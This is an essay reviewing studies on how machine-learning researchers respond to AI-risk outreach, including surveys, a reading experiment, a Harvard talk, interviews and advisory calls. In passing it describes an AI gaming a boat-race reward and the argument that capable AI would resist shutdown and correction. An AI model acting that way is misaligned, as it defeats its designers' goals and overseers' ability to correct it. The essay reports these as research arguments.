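Readers responded most favourably to Russell's passage. Field concludes that readers generally preferred arguments backed by experts to alarmist scenarios or media articles, but the differences were not statistically significant. Field also tested only one passage of each kind. Russell and Aschenbrenner differ in reputation, tone and argument, and they wrote ten years apart, so any of these differences could explain a preference for Russell. Russell's passage also did not change readers' beliefs detectably more than the others did.

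Field also asked readers what they found most implausible or problematic, and published four answers. Two criticized predictions based on trends, probably those of Aschenbrenner, who relies heavily on trends. One compared the passage to the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and dismissed the idea that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would match human intelligence. The other pointed out that transistors would have to become impossibly small if Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, continued forever.

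A third reader wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." The fourth, angry about politics, complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions on AI while enemy nations overtook it. Baum's work would predict this reaction from someone who expects a warning to lead to a law.

The tone of some of these answers suggests messenger derogation. One reader wrote that anyone with "a scientific brain" would know better than to extrapolate in this way. But Field's question invited criticism, and Field did not measure what participants thought of the writers before and after reading. Participants answered in the second half of 2024 and might now be less dismissive of people who extrapolate from AI's progress.

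Some annoyed readers may not have left any comment. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final part of the survey, which came after the reading. The other 24 may have been busy, or the passage may have put them off. Field does not report how many people each group lost. If Aschenbrenner's most hostile readers quit the survey, his passage would look more persuasive than it was, because random assignment can't keep the groups alike when different kinds of people drop out of each.

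### What the experiment could have detected

The 87 remaining participants amount to about 22 per passage. The calculation below, which is not Field's, estimates how large an effect would have to be for groups of this size to reveal it. It assumes equal groups and a simple comparison of two of them after the reading.

Opinions vary from person to person, so two groups of 22 will differ somewhat by luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance difference, is

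√(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.30 standard deviations.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds about two standard errors. A true difference of 2.8 standard errors will pass that test 80% of the time, which is the conventional target for a study's *power*, its chance of detecting an effect that exists. The smallest difference that Field could reliably detect was therefore about

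2.8 × 0.30 ≈ 0.84 standard deviations.

One standard deviation was 1.19 points on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. A passage would have had to move its readers a full point more than the baseline article did, for example from "neutral" to "disagree", which few people would expect from five minutes of reading.

A more realistic effect might be 0.29 standard deviations, the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for frightening messages, mostly about health. With 22 readers per passage, the chance of detecting an effect of that size is only about 16%. A study would need around 187 readers per passage, or almost 750 in all, to raise the chance to 80%. At Field's rate of completed surveys, this would take more than 9,000 invitations. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI authors, so a study on this scale is feasible.

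Field's before-and-after scores may detect smaller differences than these figures suggest, because subtracting a person's first answer from her second removes some of the variation between people. The improvement depends on how consistently people answer. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the smallest reliably detectable difference falls from 0.84 to about 0.53 standard deviations, but at a correlation of 0.5 it stays at 0.84. Field measured each belief with one question, and single questions tend to give noisy answers, as Swire-Thompson and colleagues found in their work on backfire.

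Combining all 87 readers gives a more precise estimate of their average change. Field could reliably have detected an average change of about 0.2 standard deviations if the correlation was 0.8, or about 0.3 if it was 0.5. Since the observed trend was towards concern, a large backfire across all the passages looks unlikely. But this analysis has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the reading from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

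The experiment could easily have missed a modest backfire or benefit from a single passage. It could also have missed opposite reactions that cancelled out. If 11 of Aschenbrenner's readers became one point more worried and 11 became one point less worried, the average would not change, although every reader had reacted strongly. An analyst could look for this by checking whether individual answers varied more in one group than in another.

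A larger study would also need a safeguard against chance results. Comparing three passages with the baseline on nine statements gives 27 comparisons. Even if none of the passages had any effect, one or two of these would probably look significant by chance. The best safeguard is to choose one or two main questions before collecting any data.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe risks. The interviews included company researchers, whom the 2024 survey had mostly missed, but did not test how reading material affects anyone's opinion.

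### The 2022 pilot

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns tested which introductions to AI safety suited machine-learning researchers. They randomly selected authors from three major 2021 conferences and gave the participants eight items to read or watch. About 28 people rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

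*Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (Gates, 2022), one of the items, was a talk by an organiser of the study. It argued that AI poses an existential risk and then described interviews with AI researchers about that risk. The table combines the three scales into an overall ranking and shows when participants encountered each item.

| Overall rank | Item | Subject | Place in the reading order |
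|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (introduction and first three posts) | Ways of thinking about future AI systems | 2nd |
| 2–3 | Gates, recorded talk | The case for risk, and researchers' views of it | 6th |
| 2–3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Short overview for language researchers | 1st, with Russell |
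| 4–5 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Common misconceptions | 7th |
| 4–5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Short overview | 1st, with Bowman |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* | Research directions | 5th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | How AI could acquire the wrong goals | 4th |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | A detailed argument that advanced AI is a serious danger | 3rd |

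Steinhardt's writing scored highest for liking, agreement, and informativeness. Carlsmith's scored lowest for liking and informativeness, and shared the lowest group with Cotra's for agreement. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or on fear. Hobbhahn formed a similar impression from conversations with academics, and Field's participants made some of the same complaints.

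The pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith took the bottom three places, although Gates and Burns thought highly of them and they were popular among effective altruists, whose movement has put a lot of money and effort into AI risk. Gates and Burns concluded that outreach needed more short technical introductions, published papers, and lists of problems that researchers could start on immediately.

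The gaps between neighbouring items were often small. Steinhardt's average liking score was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader of the study calculated that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time if the true averages were equal. That calculation assumes different people rated each item, but the same people rated both, so comparing each person's two scores would be a better test. Gates and Burns published no significance tests, and the contrast between the top and bottom of the list is more reliable than the exact order.

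The results for Russell's essay also show how much a ranking depends on the other texts tested. The essay was the best received of Field's four passages but only fourth or fifth among the eight items in the pilot. A speaker who chose it because it ranked first in Field's experiment might have missed something that researchers liked better.

### Order, names and willing readers

Every participant read the eight items in the same order, so their opinion of one could affect their opinion of the next. Carlsmith came straight after Steinhardt and may have seemed more speculative by contrast. Someone who read Carlsmith first might also have judged everything afterwards differently, which is the kind of lasting first impression that cautious speakers worry about. Gates and Burns could have tested for these effects by shuffling the order. Tiredness alone does not explain the ranking, because Gates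 and Schulman came last and did well.

Participants also knew who had written each piece. They may have applied a higher standard to people outside their profession and called an argument "philosophical" partly because a philosopher had made it. But reputation within the field can't fully explain the results, since Gates, who was not an AI researcher, came near the top, while Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, came sixth. A study could measure the effect of the author's name by showing the same essay to two groups and telling only one of them who wrote it.

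Participants could have rated the material more favourably out of politeness, because the organisers' views were easy to guess and Gates had not yet paid them. Gates doubted that this mattered much, since participants seemed happy to criticise, and politeness would not explain why they preferred some items to others.

Self-selection is probably a bigger problem. The reading list's suggested times add up to three and a half hours. Anyone who agrees to spend that long on AI safety, even for money, is likely to be more patient with the subject than a typical researcher who receives an unsolicited link. The pilot helps show which items willing readers prefer, but not how many other people would find all eight irritating.

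The study also did not measure whether researchers changed their minds. One commenter objected that Gates and Burns seemed to assume the arguments were correct and only needed better presentation. Researchers who called an argument speculative may have understood it and found it weak. In that case, the argument would need better evidence, not just a more technical style.

### The dilution objection

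Participants may have liked Steinhardt's posts because he asked them to accept so little. He argues that AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow, so researchers should expect strange new behaviour that brings opportunities and risks. The assigned posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Cotra and Carlsmith discuss that risk much more directly, and participants liked their pieces least.

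If approval falls as the claim becomes clearer, choosing material by its ratings will favor material that waters down the claim. Critics of the pilot pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have received the highest ratings. They suspected that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt, agree, and continue her career as before.

Gates's talk is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Gates spends the first 23 minutes openly making the case for existential risk. The argument starts with a real example in which designers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The AI learned to circle endlessly in one corner of the course, collecting bonuses, and never won the race.

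Gates then explains why the same kind of mistake would be more dangerous in a very capable system. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, since it cannot achieve the goal otherwise. People who try to correct the system would be obstacles, and developers might get only one chance to choose its goals properly. Gates says plainly that such a system could kill everyone without hating them, much as people step on ants that are in their way.

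Participants still gave this talk an average of 5.4 out of 7 for liking, where 4 is neutral, and rated it the second most informative. So researchers can like material that makes the full claim. Gates may have succeeded partly by moving from a concrete failure to the more speculative danger, and partly by reporting what about 100 of the audience's peers thought of the argument, which let listeners hear that someone had taken their objections seriously.

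It is only one talk, though, and participants watched it after reading Carlsmith and Cotra, so the claim was no longer new to them. They may also have enjoyed the interview results and merely put up with the argument for risk. Participants rated the assigned 48 minutes as a whole, not each half separately.

Supporters of gentler material also reply that it may work as a first step. A researcher who accepts Steinhardt's point about surprising behaviour might think about its implications and be more open to Carlsmith six months later. If so, Steinhardt's posts would be a good introduction even though they leave out the main claim. To test this, a study would have to assign some researchers to start with Steinhardt and others with Carlsmith, then ask them months later what they believed, what they had read since, and whether they could explain the danger in their own words.

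## Talks and one-to-one conversations with before-and-after measures

A speaker can notice when a listener is confused, answer an objection, or drop a point that irritates the listener. A conversation might therefore persuade researchers whom an essay would not. It might also do more damage, because an arrogant or ill-prepared speaker is harder to ignore than a dull article.

Three projects have published figures on how people responded to talks or one-to-one conversations about AI safety. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a public event at Harvard University before and after it. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and emailed most of them months later to ask how the interview had affected them. Arkose, a non-profit that offered calls to machine-learning professionals, collected feedback after each call. Only Kestin and Soares measured opinions beforehand, and they did not ask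 who in the audience worked on AI. None of the projects had a comparison group.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments from colleagues and people in AI safety. One counterargument was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

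Attendees answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The seven answer options ranged from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but only because it moved up one range and the ranges in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

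The changes depended on how much people said they had already heard about the arguments. The counts below come from the percentages Kestin and Soares published.

| Heard before the event | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 (60%) | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 (39%) | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 (22%) | 24 | 1 | +3 |
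| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 (20%) | −4 |

The one remaining person had heard nothing at all before and raised their estimate.

The bottom row is the worrying one for anyone who hopes to persuade AI researchers, because it seems to show that people who know the arguments best become less concerned when they hear them again. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's questions, such as the one about language models. If so, the two who lowered their estimates were responding to a counterargument, which would be reasonable.

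### What ten experts can show

With only ten people in the group, it is easy to see no upward movement by luck. If a proportion *p* of all such experts would raise their estimates after an event like this, the chance that none of ten would do so is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

Even if about 26% of experts would become more worried, a group of ten would contain none of them one time in 20. With a stricter cut-off of 2.5% instead of 5%, that share of experts rises to about 31%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 26% or 31%, depending on the cut-off.

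That range includes 22%, the share of people in the "great deal" group who raised their estimates. If the experts were equally likely to raise theirs, there would still be an 8% chance that none of ten would, so the survey doesn't show that the two groups differ.

The evidence that experts became less worried is even weaker, because it comes from two people. If experts who changed their minds were equally likely to become more or less worried, both would become less worried a quarter of the time, which gives the published *p*-value of 0.25. That value is one-sided, because Kestin and Soares tested for a fall among the experts and for a rise in every other group. A two-sided test would give 0.5. The average fall of four points is roughly what would result if each of the two had moved down by one range. Kestin and Soares also call the evidence for a downward trend weak.

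"Expert" also has an unusual meaning here, because the question was about how much people had heard or read about the arguments for existential risk. A full-time campaigner might choose "expert level", while an engineer who trains language models might choose "a little". The matched group included eight faculty members or academic researchers, from any subject, and 23 people who worked in scientific fields outside universities. Some of them may have been AI researchers, but there is no way to identify them.

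### Other explanations for the Harvard results

The pattern across the whole table is based on far more people than the bottom row is. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and the event may have affected the answers.

Two attendees who have read the same three articles about AI risk might describe their prior familiarity differently after a talk. One finds the talk surprising, raises her estimate, and decides that she had previously heard only "a little". The other finds nothing new in it, keeps his estimate, and says he had heard "a great deal". The table would then make newcomers look easier to persuade, even though both people arrived knowing the same amount. Kestin and Soares point out that familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event but was afterwards, and conclude that the event created the difference. But people's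 choice of labels could produce the same pattern. Asking about familiarity at the start would have avoided this problem.

Missing responses are another concern. Forty people answered only the first survey, 24 answered only the second, and about 27 answered neither. The 40 who dropped out matter most, because some may have left in disgust. How hostile would they need to have been to cancel out the overall rise?

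Among the 89 matched people, those who raised their estimates outnumbered those who lowered them by 23. To cancel that, at least 23 of the 40 dropouts (58%) would have had to lower their estimates, but only 7% of the matched group did. The matched group's estimates rose by an average of 6.4 points, or about 570 in total, so the dropouts' estimates would have had to fall by an average of about 14 points to offset the rise. This seems unlikely after an hour-long event, so dropouts probably don't explain the overall rise. They could easily explain the apparent decline among experts, though, which would disappear if two more experts had raised their estimates and gone home without answering.

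These calculations cover only people who attended. Their median estimate before the event was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Even allowing for differences in wording and changes in AI since then, the audience was unusually worried, so its reaction is a poor guide to how sceptical researchers would respond.

Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, since they saw the same question again right after an hour of hearing about extinction. Anonymity would reduce this pressure, but not remove it. Average confidence also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too, and took this as a sign that those people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally mean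 that an hour with a fluent speaker makes newcomers feel well informed. Nobody asked participants again a month later, and Nyhan's research on political beliefs found that the effects of single messages often fade.

The lack of a comparison group matters less here than in a longer study, because an hour is too short for a new AI model to come out and change people's minds. The survey still can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effects of thinking about extinction for an hour or answering the question twice.

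Soares also had a stake in the result, as the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study, and Kestin had helped run the event. This doesn't mean they misreported anything. They took the wording of one question from a well-known public statement and adapted another from an earlier survey of researchers. They also published a long list of limitations and the results for the one group that moved away from Soares's view.

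They report that the data favour an upward shift over no tendency either way by 3,734 to 1. This ratio needs some care because it compares an even split with whatever split best fits the data, and the best fit can never do worse. With 29 of 35 changes going upward, luck is still a very poor explanation for the rise, but the ratio can't show which part of the evening caused it.

### Gates's 97 interviews

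Gates's interviews are closer to the outreach that researchers usually encounter. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Sixty-six worked in academia, 21 in industry, seven in both and three at research institutes. The largest group, 38 people, were doctoral students.

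Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented two arguments and asked whether they were valid. The first, the alignment argument, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited. Fifty-five people called the alignment argument valid at some point and 40 never did. Opinions were often unsettled, and at least 18 people called it both valid and invalid in the same conversation.

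In July 2022, five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied (95%). Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take new actions in their work.

The reply rate is some evidence against avoidance, since people who want to avoid a subject tend to ignore emails about it. For comparison, *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (2023) reports a response rate of only about 54% to a follow-up four months after a retreat. But Gates's email also asked for permission to publish an anonymised transcript, which would have given even an interviewee who hated the conversation a good reason to reply.

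The 51% figure doesn't show which way the interviews changed researchers' beliefs. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, in which Gates looks for signs of who will respond well to a conversation, gives the question as "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", with yes and no as the only possible answers. A researcher who came away convinced that the case for AI risk was hopeless should have answered yes.

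Of the 82 people who replied, 47 had called the alignment argument valid during the interview, and 21 of them (45%) reported a lasting effect. So did 21 of the other 35 (60%). Half of the people who reported a lasting effect, then, had not called the argument valid during the interview. They may have found it interesting and kept thinking about it, come to accept it later, or become more certain that it was wrong, and the figures are consistent with all three.

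The pattern was the opposite for the argument about avoiding being switched off. Of the 46 people who had called it valid, 25 (54%) reported a lasting effect, compared with 17 of the other 36 (47%). The two arguments are closely related, so the differences are probably largely due to chance.

The conversations themselves contain a little evidence of how people's views shifted. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four cases that the analysts checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that those people had become more open to the idea. Believing that AGI is possible is one step towards taking the risk seriously, but it could also make someone more eager to build it.

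Interviewees also had to judge whether the interview, rather than something else they saw or read that spring, had changed their beliefs. Some may have said yes out of politeness, since Gates had conducted the interviews and also asked the follow-up questions.

### From interest to action

Of the 12 people who reported new actions, nine had called the alignment argument valid, which suggests that many were acting out of concern. Almost all of the 12 had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. Gates writes that it is hard to tell, but thinks newcomers may be more likely to experience long-term effects. The Harvard results also suggest this.

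None of the 12 had told Gates they were interested in alignment research. Thirteen other people had said they might be. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none reported doing anything new. Of the 28 people who had said no, 7 (25%) later took some action. If the 11 had been just as likely to act, there would have been only about a 4% chance that none of them would. The difference could still be a fluke, because the analysis compared a great many variables.

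A possible explanation is that the two questions concerned different things. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates suggests that researchers asked about working on alignment may have considered whether they had enough freedom to take on a related project. Someone without that freedom could honestly say no and still read a paper or add a safety test to an existing project. Whatever the reason, an outreach group that followed up only with people who expressed interest would have missed everyone who acted.

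### The questions that Gates skipped

Gates also asked some interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, and 24 of 58 (41%) said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their mind, especially if they were frustrated, and began asking explicitly only in later interviews. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* acknowledges that this inflated the percentage. If nobody else had changed their mind, the figure would be 24 of 97, about 25%.

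The same thing happened with the question about working on alignment, which Gates often skipped when people rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never arrive. Among those who never called the alignment argument valid, 68% have no recorded answer, compared with 33% of those who did. Sparing irritated people more questions was considerate and probably good outreach, but it left the least information about the people most likely to have reacted badly.

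The follow-up email avoided this problem because Gates did not choose recipients by how well their interviews had gone. The 11 people who received no email had already given permission to share their transcripts. Even if those 11 and the four who did not reply felt no effect, 43% of all interviewees reported a lasting effect and 12% reported a new action.

People who said they had changed their mind were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49. Of the 19 people who said they had not changed their mind and later answered the follow-up, seven reported a lasting effect but none reported a new action. Gates recommends the question as a quick test of how a conversation has gone but, like the follow-up, it doesn't show in which direction people changed their minds.

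### Arkose's calls

Gates later founded Arkose, which offered conversations as a service. On each call, its staff explained catastrophic risks from AI, discussed research related to the person's expertise, and suggested jobs, funding or training. Arkose spoke only once with 96% of the people it called. In a funding application, Arkose estimated that each call cost about $1,000.

Of the 311 people Arkose called, 52% gave feedback, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, so at least 41% of everyone called reported a benefit. The true figure would be 89% if everyone who gave no feedback also benefited, and about 59% if they were half as likely to benefit as those who replied. The minimum was about 42% after 161 calls and 40% after 223, so it hardly changed as calls accumulated.

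Most of the reported benefits were small. In Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*, 53 of the first 86 respondents (61.6%) expected to become involved up to three months sooner, 12 expected to gain between three months and a year, and three reported a significant change in trajectory. So 15 of the first 161 callers, or about 9%, reported a benefit of more than three months. These were also predictions, made just after a friendly conversation. Hobbhahn's experience with sympathetic academics suggests that someone who expects to start safety research three months earlier may never start.

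Later follow-ups would be more informative, but few people answered them. When Arkose applied for funding after 223 calls, it had 12 responses to its six-month survey, though some callers had not yet reached the six-month mark. Five respondents had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Outreach is meant to produce results like these, but people with good news may have been more likely to reply.

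Arkose told potential donors that some people had found their calls "actively unhelpful", and offered to provide examples on request. It believed that such cases were rare. It had also decided to hold fewer calls rather than grow quickly, partly because it did not want experienced professionals to see AI safety as junior or inexpert, which would be a form of messenger derogation.

Its feedback gives little evidence that results depended on one gifted speaker. Gates, a former Stanford postdoc, made most of the early calls. Victoria Brook, who had a background in medicine and neuroscience, then took over. Among those who gave feedback, 79% of Gates's callers and 76% of Brook's said the call had accelerated their involvement. Only 38 of Brook's callers responded, so the real difference could be considerably larger in either direction.

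### The people who never replied

Email outreach reaches many more people than the calls do. At Arkose's response rate of 2.3%, about 42 people did not respond for every one who did.

At these rates, 1,000 invitations would produce 23 responses, and if each led to a call, about nine people would report a benefit. The other 977 people would not reply. If the invitation put off just 1% of them as much as a call helped the average beneficiary, the harm would roughly equal the reported benefit. That would be a strong reaction to an email that takes a few seconds to delete, so the programme probably did more good than harm. But feedback from callers is weak evidence of the whole programme's effect, because it leaves out almost everyone who was invited.

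The response rate also fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Brook took over. Arkose thought this was mainly because it had already contacted the people who seemed most likely to be interested, and because Brook worked on British time, which made it harder for Americans to book a call. A worsening reputation could cause a similar fall, but these two reasons are enough to explain this one.

Before it closed, Arkose applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and received little or no feedback, so its staff could only guess that funders feared putting off senior researchers. Arkose had earlier given two other reasons why its approach might not deserve funding: a single call might not be enough to change someone's career direction, and the field might not be short of researchers. Arkose's closure is not evidence that its calls caused backlash.

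### Workshops and talks inside companies

The alignment workshops run by FAR.AI reach some of the researchers other outreach tends to miss. Staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and two universities helped organise the first workshop, in February 2023, and 80 leading machine-learning researchers attended it, according to *Alignment workshop talks*. *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* lists helping participants understand potential risks from advanced AI as one aim of the series. The programme included technical talks on how models work and one by Paul Christiano called "How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover".

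Attendance at the workshops has since grown, from 140 researchers in New Orleans in December 2023 (*What's New at FAR.AI*, 2023) to more than 300 in San Diego two years later (*News*). If disgust had been widespread among participants, it would have been difficult to fill later workshops. But the number of people working on AI safety was also growing, so the workshops could have lost some sceptics for good and still attracted more people.

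FAR.AI's public accounts of the series include attendance figures, recordings and testimonials, but no measures of what participants believed before and after. *Events* quotes Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, saying that the workshop was becoming her "go-to event in alignment". Her praise is informed, but she was already convinced that alignment matters.

*My First AI Safety Workshop*, a newcomer's account of the London workshop in March 2026, is more useful for comparing formats. The writer said the talks gave a quick survey of the field, but valued the one-to-one conversations more and found people more approachable than expected. But the writer was already trying to move into AI safety, and a sceptic might have found the same conversations tiresome.

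None of these projects measured a talk inside a technology company, which could go differently. Gates's interviewees could admit to doubts in private, whereas an employee at a company talk may be sitting next to her manager. Colleagues may also keep quiet if a respected engineer laughs at the speaker, or feel able to agree if he says the argument worries him. A company that planned to give the same talk to several teams could measure its effect by choosing at random which teams heard it first, then surveying all the teams before the rest heard it.

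### Comparing the formats

The table shows how much the headline results depend on who answered. The last column counts everyone who didn't answer as having felt no effect.

| Format and outcome | People reached | Answered | Reported the outcome | Minimum share of everyone reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard event: raised estimate of the risk | About 180 | 89 | 33% | 16% |
| Gates's interviews: lasting effect on beliefs | 97 | 82 | 51% | 43% |
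| Gates's interviews: new action at work | 97 | 82 | 15% | 12% |
| Gates's interviews: changed mind during the conversation | 97 | 58 | 41% | 25% |
| Arkose's calls: faster involvement in AI safety | 311 | About 162 | 78% | 41% |

These results don't establish that private conversations work better than talks. The Harvard survey recorded an increase in concern, Gates's follow-up recorded any change in belief, and Arkose's callers predicted their own behaviour. The timing also differed, from a few minutes after the event to almost half a year. The audiences had little in common, since Arkose chose people who seemed likely to benefit from a call, while many people in the Harvard audience were already so worried that they had less room to become more concerned.

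Conversations plausibly still carry less risk of backlash than talks. Gates could change the subject when someone became frustrated, and Arkose's staff could tailor their suggestions to the person's own research, neither of which a speaker can do with 180 listeners. Reactance should also be weaker when the researcher does much of the talking. But nobody has compared the two formats by randomly assigning researchers to a talk or a call.

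These results suggest that careful conversations don't usually put willing participants off. The Harvard audience became more worried on average, and many researchers told Gates and Arkose that the conversations had affected them. In both the Harvard survey and Gates's interviews, the people who had heard least beforehand seemed to respond most. In early 2022, 59% of Gates's interviewees had not heard of AI alignment. Far fewer researchers are likely to be new to the subject now, so a first conversation may achieve less than it did then.

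## Surveys of whether knowing the arguments goes with concern

Feedback on a talk or a call comes only from people who agreed to listen, but a survey can also reach researchers who have had neither. If outreach usually backfired, researchers who knew the arguments might be less worried than those who didn't, and concern might have fallen as outreach grew. Surveys so far show little sign of either pattern. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers choose what to read about AI risk, which makes it hard to tell how the reading affected them.

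### Familiarity and concern

Before the reading experiment, Field asked participants to rate how well they knew eight technical terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One was *instrumental convergence*, the name for the idea in Gates's talk that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources.

Field found that 63% of participants had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

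The table shows how familiarity with the term correlated with five of the beliefs in the survey. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two answers don't tend to rise or fall together.

| Belief | Correlation with knowing "instrumental convergence" |
|---|---|
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | −0.30 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | −0.23 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | −0.19 |
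| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 0.17 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 0.09 |

All five correlations point towards more concern among people who knew the term, but they are weak. Squaring −0.23 gives 0.05, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people called the risks overstated. The statistics in Field's appendix imply that about 80 people answered each pair of questions, so the true value of that correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.43 to −0.01.

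Familiarity had almost no relationship with whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned. Since 77% agreed that they should, at least roughly 40% of participants must have agreed without really knowing the term. Familiarity was more strongly related to views on specific objections. Of those who knew about *scalable oversight* (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

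Knowing a term is also different from understanding an argument. About half the participants agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means. And 43% barely knew the term "empirical risk minimisation", which means adjusting a model to reduce its errors on the training data, something most machine-learning researchers do routinely.

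### What might explain the correlation

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, explaining the concepts should make researchers more worried. But worried people also have more reason to read about AI risk, so concern could also cause familiarity. For example, a researcher who became anxious after seeing a model deceive its users might spend a weekend reading safety papers and learn the concepts that way.

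Some people know the terms because of their jobs. The safety researchers in Field's sample rated the claim that risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They made up about 9% of the sample, but a small group can create a correlation if it differs enough from the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much of one. Suppose safety researchers averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.1. Suppose also that familiarity had no relationship with concern within either group. Multiplying the two groups' shares of the sample by the gaps between them in familiarity (2.4) and in answers (1.7), then dividing by the standard deviations of both, gives

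0.09 × 0.91 × 2.4 × 1.7 ÷ (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ 0.21.

The correlation would be about −0.21, almost as strong as the −0.23 that Field found. It would be negative because the group that knew more was less inclined to call the risks overstated. The familiarity scores are guesses, but the calculation shows that Field's result may reveal little about ordinary researchers. Recalculating Field's correlation without the safety researchers would be a simple check.

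Backlash could even produce the same correlation. If a bad talk put off a group of researchers and they avoided the subject for years, they would be unconcerned and know few of the terms. In a survey, they would look like people whom nobody had reached. Field asked what participants knew, but to tell these groups apart would also have needed to ask what outreach they had encountered and how they had reacted.

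AI Impacts found a similar pattern in a much larger survey in 2023. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave 5%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues warn in a 2024 preprint on the survey that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned. In the Harvard audience, familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event.

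These results count against one simple form of backlash, in which most researchers who learn the arguments dismiss them. If that were common, those who knew the arguments best should have been less worried, unless researchers who were already worried had done far more of the reading.

### Has concern fallen as outreach grew?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers with nearly identical questions since 2016. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the three surveys.

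AI Impacts asked respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it already does. It defined such research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving AI's capabilities. It also asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

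| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 17% | 15% |
| Want safety research prioritised more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
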